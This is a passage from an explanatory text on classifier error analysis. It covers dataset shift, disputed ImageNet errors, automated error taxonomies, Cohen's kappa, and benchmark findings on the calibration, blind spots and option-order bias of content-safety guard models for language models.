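Leave-one-dataset-out testing may make a classifier look worse than it will be in practice. Operators can train on messages from their own platform. Research datasets also differ from each other in layout, length and source far more than a platform's messages differ from one month to the next. And leaving out a dataset that contains only malicious prompts may remove most examples of a particular kind of prompt from the training data.

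Some of Fomin's results address parts of this complaint. The gap isn't limited to datasets with a single category, since accuracy was also 12.5 points lower on average when Fomin left out each of five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and benign prompts. In a harsher test, Fomin left out every dataset in a category at once, and accuracy on direct requests for harmful content fell from 71% to 45%. Other datasets of the same kind had evidently helped the classifier in the original test, so that test was easier than one with an entirely new kind of prompt. Some benign prompts also appeared in more than one dataset, which made the original test slightly easier than intended.

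A poor threshold explains some of the errors. The best thresholds for the left-out datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, but Fomin used 0.5 for all of them. An operator with some labelled messages from a new platform could choose a better threshold and recover some of the lost performance. On the dataset with the 25-point drop in accuracy, however, the best threshold would have improved the F1 score by less than one point.

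Drops of this size also seem to happen in real use. Patel and colleagues combined results for the sepsis model from 11 hospital sites and got an average AUC of 0.65 for its first version, 11 to 18 points below the AUCs Epic had reported. Fomin's probes lost about 8 to 17 points. The comparison is loose because different definitions of sepsis account for some of the hospitals' drop, but operators face changes in definition too.

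The complaint is strongest for a classifier that will only be used on data from the same source as its training data. A better test for such a classifier is to train it on older messages and test it on newer ones. Fomin acknowledges that the result of leaving out datasets depends on which datasets the developers have. If all of them were made in similar ways, the test is too easy, and if none resembles real messages, the result could be too high or too low. Training one classifier per dataset can also take a long time, although each of Fomin's probes took only minutes.

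Suppose the fictional filter's training data come from five platforms, and all the dialect messages come from one of them. Training the filter without that platform and then testing it there shows how it would do on a dialect it has never seen. That platform's operator already has labelled dialect messages and would learn more by testing the filter on next month's messages. An operator launching the filter in a region with a different dialect, and with no labelled messages from it, should plan for a result closer to the lower score on the left-out platform.

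## Disputed errors and disputed categories

An operator who sorts the fictional filter's 100 misses into categories assumes that all 100 are mistakes and that another person would sort them in much the same way. Either assumption can be wrong, because labels can be incorrect, some cases have more than one right answer, and careful assessors can put the same error in different categories.

### Rechecking the last errors on ImageNet

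ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for about a decade researchers judged image classifiers by their accuracy on it. Each photograph originally had one label, although roughly a fifth show objects from several categories. A classifier that answered "barn" for a picture of an ox beside a barn was marked wrong if the label was "ox". Other researchers later listed the acceptable answers for 20,000 of the photographs, and by that measure the best classifiers of 2022 were right more than 96% of the time.

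*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examines all 676 photographs that one of these classifiers still got wrong. For 221 of them, no earlier classifier had given the same answer, so nobody had judged whether it was acceptable. Five reviewers rated each of these answers separately, discussed any they disagreed on, and then took a majority vote. The discussion mattered because one reviewer sometimes noticed evidence that the other four had missed. In one case, the classifier had called a plain yellow car a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same model with the same design of number plate.

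Of the 676 recorded mistakes, the reviewers cleared 140 that were new answers, then examined the other 536 in detail and cleared another 158. These 298 cases (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the answer was acceptable, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong. A second classifier and a second set of photographs gave similar results. Of 100 recorded mistakes the reviewers sampled from the second set, 47 were right answers or had faulty labels.

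The reviewers could see the classifier's answer while they judged it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. They also reviewed only recorded mistakes. If a classifier's answer matches a wrong label, it counts as correct and nobody checks it, so this kind of review can lower the error rate but never raise it.

Suppose moderators recheck only the fictional filter's 100 misses and decide that 20 of the messages are harmless after all. The miss rate falls from 10% to 80 of 980, or 8.2%. But if 40 of the 8,550 messages counted as correctly let through are really threats that the labellers misread, correcting those labels too gives 120 misses among 1,020 harmful messages, a rate of 11.8%. The operator would have to recheck a random sample of the answers counted as correct to find this out.

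Faulty scoring rules can create false errors even when the labels are right. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested how far developers can compress small language models before they stop working as agents. In an early version of the test, the scoring program marked an answer wrong if reasonable rounding of an intermediate result had slightly changed the final number. This affected 14 of 96 recorded arithmetic failures and made the models seem to break down at a milder level of compression than they really did.

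### Major and minor errors

Vasudevan and colleagues rated each of the 378 remaining mistakes as major or minor. A major mistake is obviously wrong to someone who understands the categories, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. A minor mistake is subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were major, which is 23% of the original 676.

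They also sorted the mistakes into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar categories | 64.0% | A wall clock called a sundial |
| Object with no ImageNet category, given the name of a similar one | 14.3% | A chinchilla called a hamster |
| Answer suggested by the surroundings | 13.8% | A desk with a screen and mouse called a desktop computer |
| Unusual example of its category | 7.9% | An odd-looking stove called a hamper |

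Most pairs of confused categories came up only once or twice, so collecting more pictures for a few categories would have fixed few of the errors. Most of the fictional filter's misses come from one dialect, so collecting more examples of that dialect could help more.

The researchers then built a small test set, ImageNet-M. They ran three more classifiers, trained differently, on the photographs where the first classifier had made its 155 major mistakes. They kept the 68 photographs on which at least three of the four classifiers made a major mistake, and tried to add every acceptable label that no classifier had suggested. A good classifier should be able to get all 68 right.

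The first classifier necessarily scored zero, and the other three got 9, 19 and 24 right. A newer classifier that was not used in the selection got 42. But most of the much older and weaker classifiers got between 10 and 25, about as many as the strong classifiers that were used to choose the photographs. The set consists of photographs that were hard for particular classifiers from 2022, so a score on it is weak evidence of general quality. Vasudevan and colleagues also advise against relying on the score alone. A classifier with 40 right answers and 28 minor mistakes may be better than one with 55 right answers and 13 major mistakes.

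### Automating the review

Five people can't recheck every new classifier by hand. Peychev, Müller and colleagues, in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023), replaced the reviewers with a program and ran it on 962 classifiers. For each answer that differs from the original label, the program goes through these steps and stops at the first that applies:

1. Accept the answer if its category includes the labelled one or means the same. "Tusker", an animal with tusks, is acceptable for an African elephant.
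2. Accept the answer if it names something else in the photograph, according to the lists of acceptable labels.
3. Call the error a confusion of similar categories if the answer and a correct label belong to the same group. The researchers drew up 161 such groups by asking which categories an untrained person might confuse, such as a French horn and a cornet.
4. Check for an object that has no ImageNet category. The program finds the ten most similar training photographs. If any of them belongs to the same group as the answer, something like the answer is probably in the picture. A second model then chooses the best name from a list that includes names outside ImageNet. If it picks an outside name, the error goes in this category.
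5. Call the photograph an unusual example if Vasudevan and colleagues' reviewers had already done so.
6. Blame the surroundings if the answer and a correct label often appear together in other photographs. One classifier answered "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains with no skis in it.
7. Count anything left over as a severe, unexplained failure.

The program assigned a category to 316 of the 378 mistakes the reviewers had sorted, and chose the same category as the reviewers for 73% of those. If the 62 unexplained mistakes count as disagreements, the figure drops to 61%. The two agreed least about surroundings, a category in which the program put only 7 of the 52 mistakes the reviewers had put there. Peychev and colleagues inspected the 85 mistakes with conflicting categories and found the reviewers' choice clearly better for only 32, but they were judging their own program.

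Across the 962 classifiers, the share of severe failures fell quickly as accuracy rose. This trend offers only limited reassurance, because the program infers severity from the type of failure and treats every confusion of similar categories as minor. The reviewers judged severity separately and found many such confusions obviously wrong. These confusions make up 36 of the 68 mistakes in ImageNet-M. For the first classifier, the reviewers counted 155 major mistakes, while the program counted only 62 severe ones.

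Both studies are now out of date as descriptions of the errors image classifiers make. In 2022, the second classifier that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed was already right on 98.6% of a sample of 1,000 photographs, compared with 97.4% for the best human labeller, so ImageNet left little room to measure further improvement. The program is also hard to reuse, because a new dataset needs its own groups of similar categories and lists of acceptable labels. Later projects also sort errors automatically, but they do so for language models and agents, and they have a language model devise the categories as well.

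### Cohen's kappa

An agreement of 73% may be impressive or poor, depending on how often the two sides would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed share of cases on which two assessors agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each assessor assigned categories at random, using each category as often as that assessor actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

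Suppose two moderators sort the fictional filter's 100 misses by whether the filter failed because of unfamiliar wording or because it lacked context.

| | Second moderator: wording | Second moderator: context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator: wording | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First moderator: context | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two moderators agree on 80 of the 100 misses, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would choose "wording" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "context" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. If each moderator had used both categories equally often and they had still agreed on 80 misses, kappa would be 0.60.

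Correcting for chance agreement also matters for Peychev and colleagues' program. The program and the reviewers each put about 70% of the 316 mistakes in the largest category, so they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. Kappa is about 0.44, which is better than chance but too low for the program to replace the reviewers in classifying individual mistakes.

### Reviews that every classifier got wrong

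de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, studied reviews that five classifiers had all wrongly labelled as positive or negative. They took 60 from a collection of Amazon product reviews and 60 from each of two collections of film reviews. All five classifiers relied on the language model BERT to represent the text, so a review that BERT represented badly could mislead all of them at once.

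Eight assessors took part, half with a background in computer science and half in linguistics. Four of them judged each review. They first decided whether the classifiers or the label was wrong, and then chose one of six explanations:

- The text is sarcastic or figurative.
- It contains positive and negative opinions, and neither dominates.
- It gives too few clues to its sentiment.
- It gives enough clues, but the classifier still got it wrong.
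- The label is wrong.
- None of these applies.

The assessors examined reviews where all five classifiers disagreed with the label. They judged the label wrong for a third of the product reviews, 17% of the film reviews from one collection and 7% of those from the other. These percentages overstate the error rates of the whole collections, because such reviews are unusually likely to have bad labels.

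It's also debatable whether the labels on the product reviews were wrong. The researchers derived them from the customers' star ratings. One review with a positive label says that a rope broke after a couple of months. The customer may have clicked the wrong star, or may have liked the rope anyway. The label may record the rating correctly even if it describes the text poorly. A developer should keep the label if the goal is to predict ratings, but change it if the goal is to detect complaints.

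Among the other explanations, mixed opinions were the most common for product reviews, at 30%. Sarcasm was common in film reviews but almost absent from product reviews. In every collection, the assessors put at least a quarter of the reviews in the group with enough clues. This category describes a failure without explaining it, so they reread those 52 reviews, looking for ten features of language. Comparisons and contrasts such as "uneven but often hilarious" accounted for about half of the cases among product reviews. In one of the film collections, a third of the cases required outside knowledge, for example about a director.

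De Andrade and colleagues report about 82% agreement on the six explanations and conclude that their taxonomy is effective. But they counted a review as agreed whenever one explanation got the most votes, even if it got only two of the four. Four people choosing among six explanations at random would meet this standard about 65% of the time. The evidence that the assessors agreed on who was wrong is stronger. All four gave the same answer for 33 of the 60 product reviews, whereas random choices among the three options ("model", "human" and "I don't know") would produce about two such cases.

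### How the order of the rules decides the result

De Andrade and colleagues' assessors had to pick one explanation for each error, even when a review was both sarcastic and mislabeled. Automated schemes need a rule for errors that fit more than one category, and that rule can affect the resulting breakdown more than the errors themselves do.

In Prejzner's study, a program attached tags to each failure, such as "wrong final answer" or "tools used in the wrong order". A second set of rules then assigned each failure a single category based on its tags. Any failure with a wrong final answer counted as an arithmetic error, whatever other tags it had. Of the rest, those with badly formatted output counted as format errors, and those with missing, misordered or unexpected steps counted as tool errors.

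These rules classified 130 of Llama-PLLuM-8B's 140 failures as arithmetic errors. But 90 of the 140 also had tags for tool errors, and only 39 had tags from a single category. Checking the categories in the reverse order would have changed the labels of 101 failures. A developer might then have worked on how the model plans its steps instead of giving it a calculator.

Prejzner therefore relied on the tags themselves to describe this model. At the mildest level of compression, it had 74 tags for content problems and 29 for format problems, regardless of rule order. But this method can count one defect twice. For example, another model often wrote a tool's name in the wrong place. The program rejected the step as badly formatted, so the tool never ran, and the failure was tagged as both a format problem and a missing step.

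The fictional filter's misses show the same effect, because many of the dialect misses are also confident errors.

| Misses | Confident | Less confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| All others | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the operator checks for the dialect first, the report lists 60 dialect misses, 15 confident errors and 25 others. If the operator checks confidence first, the first two counts swap. Either list makes one problem look four times as large as the other, although each affects 60 messages and 45 messages have both. The table avoids this by showing both properties at once.

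### Letting a language model devise the categories

Assessors who start with a fixed list of error categories tend to find what is on it. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to build the list from the errors. For each wrong answer, the model identifies what a correct answer requires, compares the wrong answer with those requirements, and writes a short label for the first major error. It then groups the labels into categories in batches, revising the categories with each new batch. Finally, it assigns every error to one category.

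The researchers applied this method to about 7,000 failures by 83 language models on 35 datasets and got 17 categories. The most common, at 16%, was leaving out something the question asked for. They say earlier work had hardly discussed this error, so a list drawn up in advance might well have lacked it.

The categories depended partly on how the researchers ran the method. With a larger sample and a reworded prompt, 88% of the original categories reappeared, compared with only 52% with a smaller sample and a smaller model. The labels for individual errors were less stable. When the researchers compared labels from differently worded prompts in 100 cases, a quarter of the pairs described different errors. The results could also change under a different priority rule, such as choosing the most harmful error instead of the first major one.

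ErrorMap needs answers that show some reasoning, so it can't analyse a bare label. The fictional filter outputs only a score and a category. A language model could read the missed messages and suggest what they have in common, but this would describe the messages, not the filter's reasoning. The operator would have to check the suggestion on new messages, as with any slice defined after looking at errors.

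Cemri and colleagues also derive categories from errors, but they build a separate list for each AI agent. Lists for six kinds of task overlapped by only 14% on average. Before accepting a list, the researchers have four language models apply it to new records of the agent's work, and they revise it if average kappa for broad types of failure is below 0.75. They state that this check shows only that the models can apply the list consistently, not that its categories are correct.

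The test of correctness used 117 records in which four software engineers had marked the errors. Language models using the derived list agreed with the engineers on the broad type of error with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.52 when the models used the engineers' own list. For the 20 detailed categories, kappa was only about 0.34, even with a more careful procedure. Labels from the derived list are therefore better evidence of the general type of failure than of the specific category.

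A fixed list of failures can be nearly as useful as one derived from a system's own failures. In one test, a coding agent solved 35 of 50 tasks when it checked its work against a list derived from its own failures, 34 with a general list of 14 failures, and 30 with free-form reflection and no list. Most of the benefit in this small test seems to have come from having a list at all.

### Is there a true taxonomy to find?

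Cemri and colleagues avoid saying that their method "infers" a taxonomy, because the word would suggest a hidden true one, "when there is none". The examples above support this view. The fictional filter's misses divide equally well by dialect and by confidence, and nothing about the messages makes either division the true one. An operator needs the division by dialect to decide what training data to collect, and needs both to decide which messages to send to moderators.

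Some taxonomies are still better than others. Whether a message is in the dialect is a matter of fact, and so is the filter's miss rate on such messages. Claims about causes can also be tested. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested one by removing dolphin pictures from the training data. If an operator files a miss under "too little training data" and more data doesn't help, the category was wrong for that miss, even if every assessor agreed on it.

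Agreement is therefore necessary for a useful category but not sufficient. Two moderators could sort the misses by the first letter of each message with a kappa of 1, and the categories would still be useless. A useful category also has to hold for new cases and affect what someone does. Vasudevan and colleagues separated objects with no ImageNet category from other confusions for a practical reason. More pictures of hamsters won't enable a classifier to identify a chinchilla if it has no "chinchilla" label, but a classifier that recognises unfamiliar objects could decline to answer. There is little point in arguing over whether a message is sarcastic or ambiguous if an operator would send both kinds to the same moderator and do nothing else about either.

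A list of categories can also be more useful if it stays fixed. Cemri and colleagues update theirs as an agent changes, merging some categories and adding others. This keeps the list relevant but makes results harder to compare over time, since a category can shrink because the agent improved or because some errors were moved to another category. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues offer a fixed list of 17 categories partly for this reason. To keep a list current and still track progress, an operator can save old errors and sort them again whenever the list changes.

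## Failures of content-safety filters for language models

A content-safety filter for a language model checks what users ask, what the model answers, or both. The application can then block a flagged request before it reaches the model or withhold a flagged answer. Some operators use a guard model, a language model trained for this job, while others instruct a general-purpose model to act as the filter. Both are classifiers, and recent studies have measured several kinds of failure on the same filters.

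*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how most guard models work. The guard receives a list of forbidden kinds of content and the conversation to check, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the kind of harm. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, so evaluators convert the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into two probabilities that add up to 1. The larger one is the guard's confidence.

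### Two models with opposite errors

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested filters on the same items from seven public datasets:

- BeaverTails has requests with answers, covering 14 kinds of harm.
- XSTest has harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with similar requests that are unsafe.
- Ethics describes everyday actions that are moral or immoral.
- WildGuard has harmful and benign requests, some of them disguised.
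- Aegis has requests and conversations.
- ToxiChat has offensive and inoffensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen has statements about social groups, often without any slur.

Hu took about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful, and asked six general-purpose models to choose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag). The last column of the table gives the error rate on the half of the items where the model was more confident, which are the ones left to the model if people review the rest.

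| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Overall error rate | Calibration error | Error rate after half go to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 16.8% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
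| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 36.8% | 33.2% |

Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, including a person's statement that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. Replacing one model with the other would exchange a high rate of false positives for a high rate of missed harmful content, or the reverse.

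The averages combine error rates that differ widely between datasets. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails but 16% of those in XSTest. On Aegis its usual pattern reversed, with 41% false alarms and 21% misses. Leaving any one dataset out of the averages didn't change how the models ranked, but an operator whose messages resemble a single dataset should look at that dataset's figures.

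### Why the best-calibrated model missed the most

Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo had the lowest calibration error but also the highest miss rate. (Hu left out Qwen2.5-32B because some of its tests used a compressed version of the model.) An inaccurate model can still have a low calibration error if it isn't very confident. The published figures imply that OLMo was right 68% of the time with an average confidence of about 80%, while Gemma was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of over 99%. Gemma's confidence therefore gave less warning of its errors.

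OLMo's overall calibration error is also lower because two errors partly cancel. On harmful items, it was right only 46% of the time with a confidence of about 77%, a calibration error of 31 percentage points. On benign items, it was slightly underconfident, with an accuracy of 90% and a confidence of about 84%. Llama's calibration error was 3 points on harmful items but 73 points on benign items, most of which it wrongly flagged.

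Hu found that all six models were overconfident overall. On average, they were 94% confident but right only 74% of the time. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9 for Llama, and a temperature of 9 reduces a confidence of 0.99 to about 0.62. After scaling, calibration error was 3.5 points for Mistral, 3.7 for Gemma and 4.8 for OLMo, so OLMo lost its calibration advantage. Scaling didn't change any of the models' answers, so OLMo still missed 54% of the harmful items.

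Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. These scores were better calibrated than the models' probabilities for all six models, but worse at ranking errors. The probabilities, if available, are therefore better for choosing items to review.

### How much review helps

Sending people the half of the items that the models were less confident about reduced the average error rate from 26% on all items to 15% on the rest. The benefit varied by model, as the half sent for review contained 84% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors, 76% of Gemma's and only 62% of OLMo's.

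Review doesn't make up for a poor choice of model here. Reviewing a fifth of the items lowered OLMo's error rate only from 32% to 29%. With half of the items under review, OLMo was still wrong on 25% of the rest, while Gemma was wrong on 17% without any review. Reviewing half of all messages is also more than most platforms could afford.

### How the best choice changes with prevalence

Hu combines the two error rates into an expected cost per message:

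R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. The table applies the formula to 1,000 messages, giving each false alarm a weight of 1. The last row is for a filter that flags nothing.

| | 5% harmful, errors equally bad | 5% harmful, misses 10 times as bad | 50% harmful, errors equally bad | 50% harmful, misses 10 times as bad |
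|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 120 | 364 | 320 | 2,754 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 181 | 220 | 137 | 528 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 262 | 296 | 174 | 511 |
| Flags nothing | 50 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

Of the six models, OLMo has the lowest weighted error when harmful messages are rare and misses and false alarms are equally bad. Gemma has the lowest when harmful messages are common and misses are much worse than false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest in the other two cases.

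However, OLMo's advantage disappears if the operator can do without a filter. In the first column, flagging nothing gives less than half the loss of using OLMo. Let x be λ × π / (1 − π), the weight of the harmful messages relative to the benign ones. On the published error rates, OLMo has a lower loss than Qwen2.5-32B only if x is below 0.19, and a lower loss than no filter only if x is above 0.21. No value of x meets both conditions, so OLMo is never the best of the three options, at a prevalence of 5% or any other.

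The comparison also uses a threshold of 0.5 for every model, because each model's answer was the option it assigned the higher probability. An operator who set the threshold according to how harmful each type of error is would get different error rates from the same model, and might find that a lower threshold removes many of OLMo's misses.

### Dedicated guard models

Hu ran four guard models on six of the datasets, leaving out Ethics because content-safety guards aren't designed to judge everyday morality.

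| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama accounts for much of that average. Without Llama, the general models' average false-alarm rate is about 23%. OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B had rates of about 11% and 16% on these six datasets, both lower than the Aegis guard's.

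ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm. It missed most of the harmful content in BeaverTails, which covers many more types. ShieldGemma may be working as its developers intended, but an operator who expects it to catch every kind of harm would find that it systematically misses a large share. WildGuard and Aegis had the lowest miss rates of the four guards. Their training data overlap with the datasets of the same names, so their results on those datasets may be too favorable.

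### Overconfidence in guard models

Liu and colleagues had earlier measured the calibration of nine guard models on public datasets. The lowest average calibration error of any guard was 14.4% for classifying requests and 11.4% for classifying responses. Several guards made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

The results varied greatly between datasets. The original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 9% on one set of requests and 68% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A two-way classifier's confidence is never below 50%, so underconfidence alone can't produce an error above 50%. Llama Guard must therefore have confidently called many of the HarmBench requests safe.

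Liu and colleagues also found that the request can affect how some guards classify the answer. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, replaced every answer with a blank space, and asked the guards to classify only the answer. A blank answer is harmless after any request, but Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe requests and 16% after unsafe ones. A guard like this may flag a refusal because the request before it was harmful. Single words could also have a large effect. When the whole request was the word "unsafe", the original Llama Guard's probability of "safe" was 18%, compared with 76% for a blank request.

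Temperature scaling helped much less in this study than in Hu's. The original Llama Guard's average calibration error on requests fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and the error of the guard MD-Judge on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. This is probably because Liu and colleagues chose each temperature on XSTest and applied it to other datasets, while Hu chose and tested temperatures on items from the same pool. An operator without labelled messages from their own platform should expect an improvement closer to Liu's than to Hu's.

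Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures a guard's bias toward "safe" or "unsafe" when the input is blank, then corrects its other answers for that bias. For requests, this reduced Llama Guard 2's average error from 22.9% to 20.0% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change which answer a guard gives.

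Some newer guards are better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard that hides parts of a text and tests whether it reconstructs them better when it assumes the text is safe or when it assumes the text is unsafe. Because the guard has to account for the whole text, a few suspicious words should have less influence. Its calibration error was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard.

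Guards that write out their reasoning before answering can be hard to tune because their scores are too extreme. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares such a guard with one that gives only a label. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which rescaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of its scores as almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves hardly any room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Operators also can't use its scores to choose doubtful cases for review.

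### Blind spots in particular categories of harm

Safety-Flag gives error rates by dataset, so it doesn't show which kinds of harm a filter misses. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) measured this by testing 33 systems from 17 developers, including guard models, commercial moderation services and general-purpose models. Of the 33 systems, 24 classified requests and 23 classified answers.

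There are 300 benign requests and 100 in each of 11 categories of harm, such as privacy, self-harm and hate speech. The researchers wrote some of the requests themselves, took some from existing datasets and generated others with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every request and kept only clear cases. A language model wrote the answers, which cover ten of the categories.

The best guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, detected 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the benign ones. Several general-purpose models did nearly as well. But a system with a high overall detection rate can still do poorly in one category. Waibl and colleagues define a blind spot as a category in which a system's detection rate is at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate on the same dataset.

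Tests of 12 systems revealed 30 blind spots. GPT-5.2, for example, detected 89.5% of harmful requests overall but only 66.6% of those about self-harm. It did not have this weakness when classifying answers, where it detected 95.2% of the harmful ones about self-harm. Llama Guard 4 detected 82.3% of harmful answers overall but only 43.0% in a category called "integrity and quality", which includes advice on taking credit for a colleague's work.

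Comparing a filter's detection rate for each type of harmful request with its overall rate separates a local weakness from general weakness, but it can also hide serious failures. ShieldGemma-2B, a smaller relative of the guard in Safety-Flag, detected only 18.3% of harmful requests and none of those about hacking or privacy. It still had no blind spot by this measure, because a blind spot must be 20 points below the overall rate, which is impossible when that rate is 18.3%.

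The definition also doesn't fully separate a system's own weaknesses from categories that are difficult for most systems. Twelve of the 30 blind spots are in "integrity and quality", where systems detected 66% of requests on average, the lowest rate of any category. Another seven are in harmful manipulation, also one of the harder categories. GPT-5.2's weakness on self-harm requests is more specific to that model, because systems detected 78% of those requests on average.

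Waibl and colleagues warn that sampling noise may explain gaps close to the threshold. Each detection rate is based on about 100 items, so its 95% interval is roughly ±9 points. Twelve of the 30 gaps are smaller than 25 points, and another 100 items could move some of them below the threshold and other categories above it, so the count of 30 is approximate.

The weaknesses themselves are much less likely to be due to chance. If a system were equally good at every category, a 20-point shortfall on 100 items would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. Across the 494 combinations of system, dataset and category examined, chance alone would probably not have produced even one blind spot. However, a differently worded set of self-harm requests could give a different result.

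### Small samples and missing groups

Safety-Flag has only about 100 benign and 100 harmful items per dataset. This is enough to distinguish Llama from OLMo (Hu got the same ranking by F1 score with half as many items), but not enough to rule out rare failures. Five of the six general models missed none of the harmful requests in XSTest, but a perfect result on 100 items is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.7%.

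In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 benign requests, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. On a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, a 1.3% rate would produce about 129 false alarms for every 95 harmful messages caught. The benign requests were also clearly benign, and Waibl and colleagues expect more false alarms on borderline ones.

Safety-Flag is entirely in English, and BELLS-O's moderation datasets are almost entirely in English. Hu doesn't report error rates by dialect or social group, so a filter with the fictional filter's weakness could do well on Safety-Flag without anyone noticing the problem. Newer tests cover some of these gaps. For instance, *TRACE* (2026) tests guards in English and Chinese.

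Most of the general-purpose models in Safety-Flag date from 2023 to 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the latest models. Hu also ran the newer GPT-5.4 mini for reference. It raised false alarms on 9.7% of benign items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. Both rates are lower than OLMo's, but the miss rate is still high. Results can also change while a model's name stays the same. GPT-5.2's detection rate for requests in BELLS-O was 4.3 points lower than in a test about six months earlier, and the researchers couldn't identify the reason.

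### When datasets disagree about what is harmful

Descriptions of immoral actions in the Ethics dataset count as content to flag, although many platforms would have no reason to block them. OLMo missed 79% of these items. Its average miss rate is still about 50% without Ethics, so disagreement over what to flag doesn't explain its poor result.

To check the labels, Hu had two newer language models classify 150 items from six of the datasets without seeing the original labels. Overall agreement with the labels was high, with a kappa of 0.89 for one model and 0.87 for the other. On Aegis, kappa was only 0.68 and 0.61, while the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. Some of the Aegis labels may therefore be wrong or follow a different policy. The check is rough because it covers only 25 items per dataset and the two models could make the same mistakes.

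Policy also affects how evaluators score a filter. Qwen3Guard can label a request "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. The larger version detects 94.9% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O if the controversial label counts as harmful, and 82.3% if it doesn't. Evaluators can avoid a hidden disagreement over policy by giving the filter a policy with each case and asking whether the case violates it. *UniGuard* (2026) uses two test sets of this kind, although a filter that does well on them could still apply a particular platform's policy badly.

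### Answers that depend on the order of the options

The most serious problem with Safety-Flag's headline figures is that they can depend on which option is labelled A and which B. Hu swapped the two options for four models on three datasets, so that A meant "do not flag" and B meant "flag". In four of the 12 combinations, a model that had mostly missed harmful items now mostly raised false alarms, or the reverse.

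| | False alarms, original order | False alarms, options swapped | Misses, original order | Misses, options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo on Ethics | 3% | 73% | 80% | 2% |
| OLMo on WildGuard | 5% | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemma on Ethics | 26% | 4% | 6% | 46% |
| Gemma on WildGuard | 25% | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| Llama on XSTest | 97% | 33% | 0% | 3% |

Hu attributes the reversals to a bias toward one answer position in OLMo and Gemma. Llama still raised more false alarms than misses after the swap, but its average false-alarm rate on the three datasets fell from 88% to 37%. Much of Llama's tendency to flag nearly everything therefore depended on which letter meant "flag". Rewording the instructions changed the direction of the errors less often, in only one of the 12 combinations, but it cut Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

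The comparison with guard models is weaker because the guards answered in the format their developers had trained them on, while the general models had to choose a letter. The letter format may have caused some of the general models' extra false alarms. A fairer test would present each item with the answer options in both orders and average the two probabilities.

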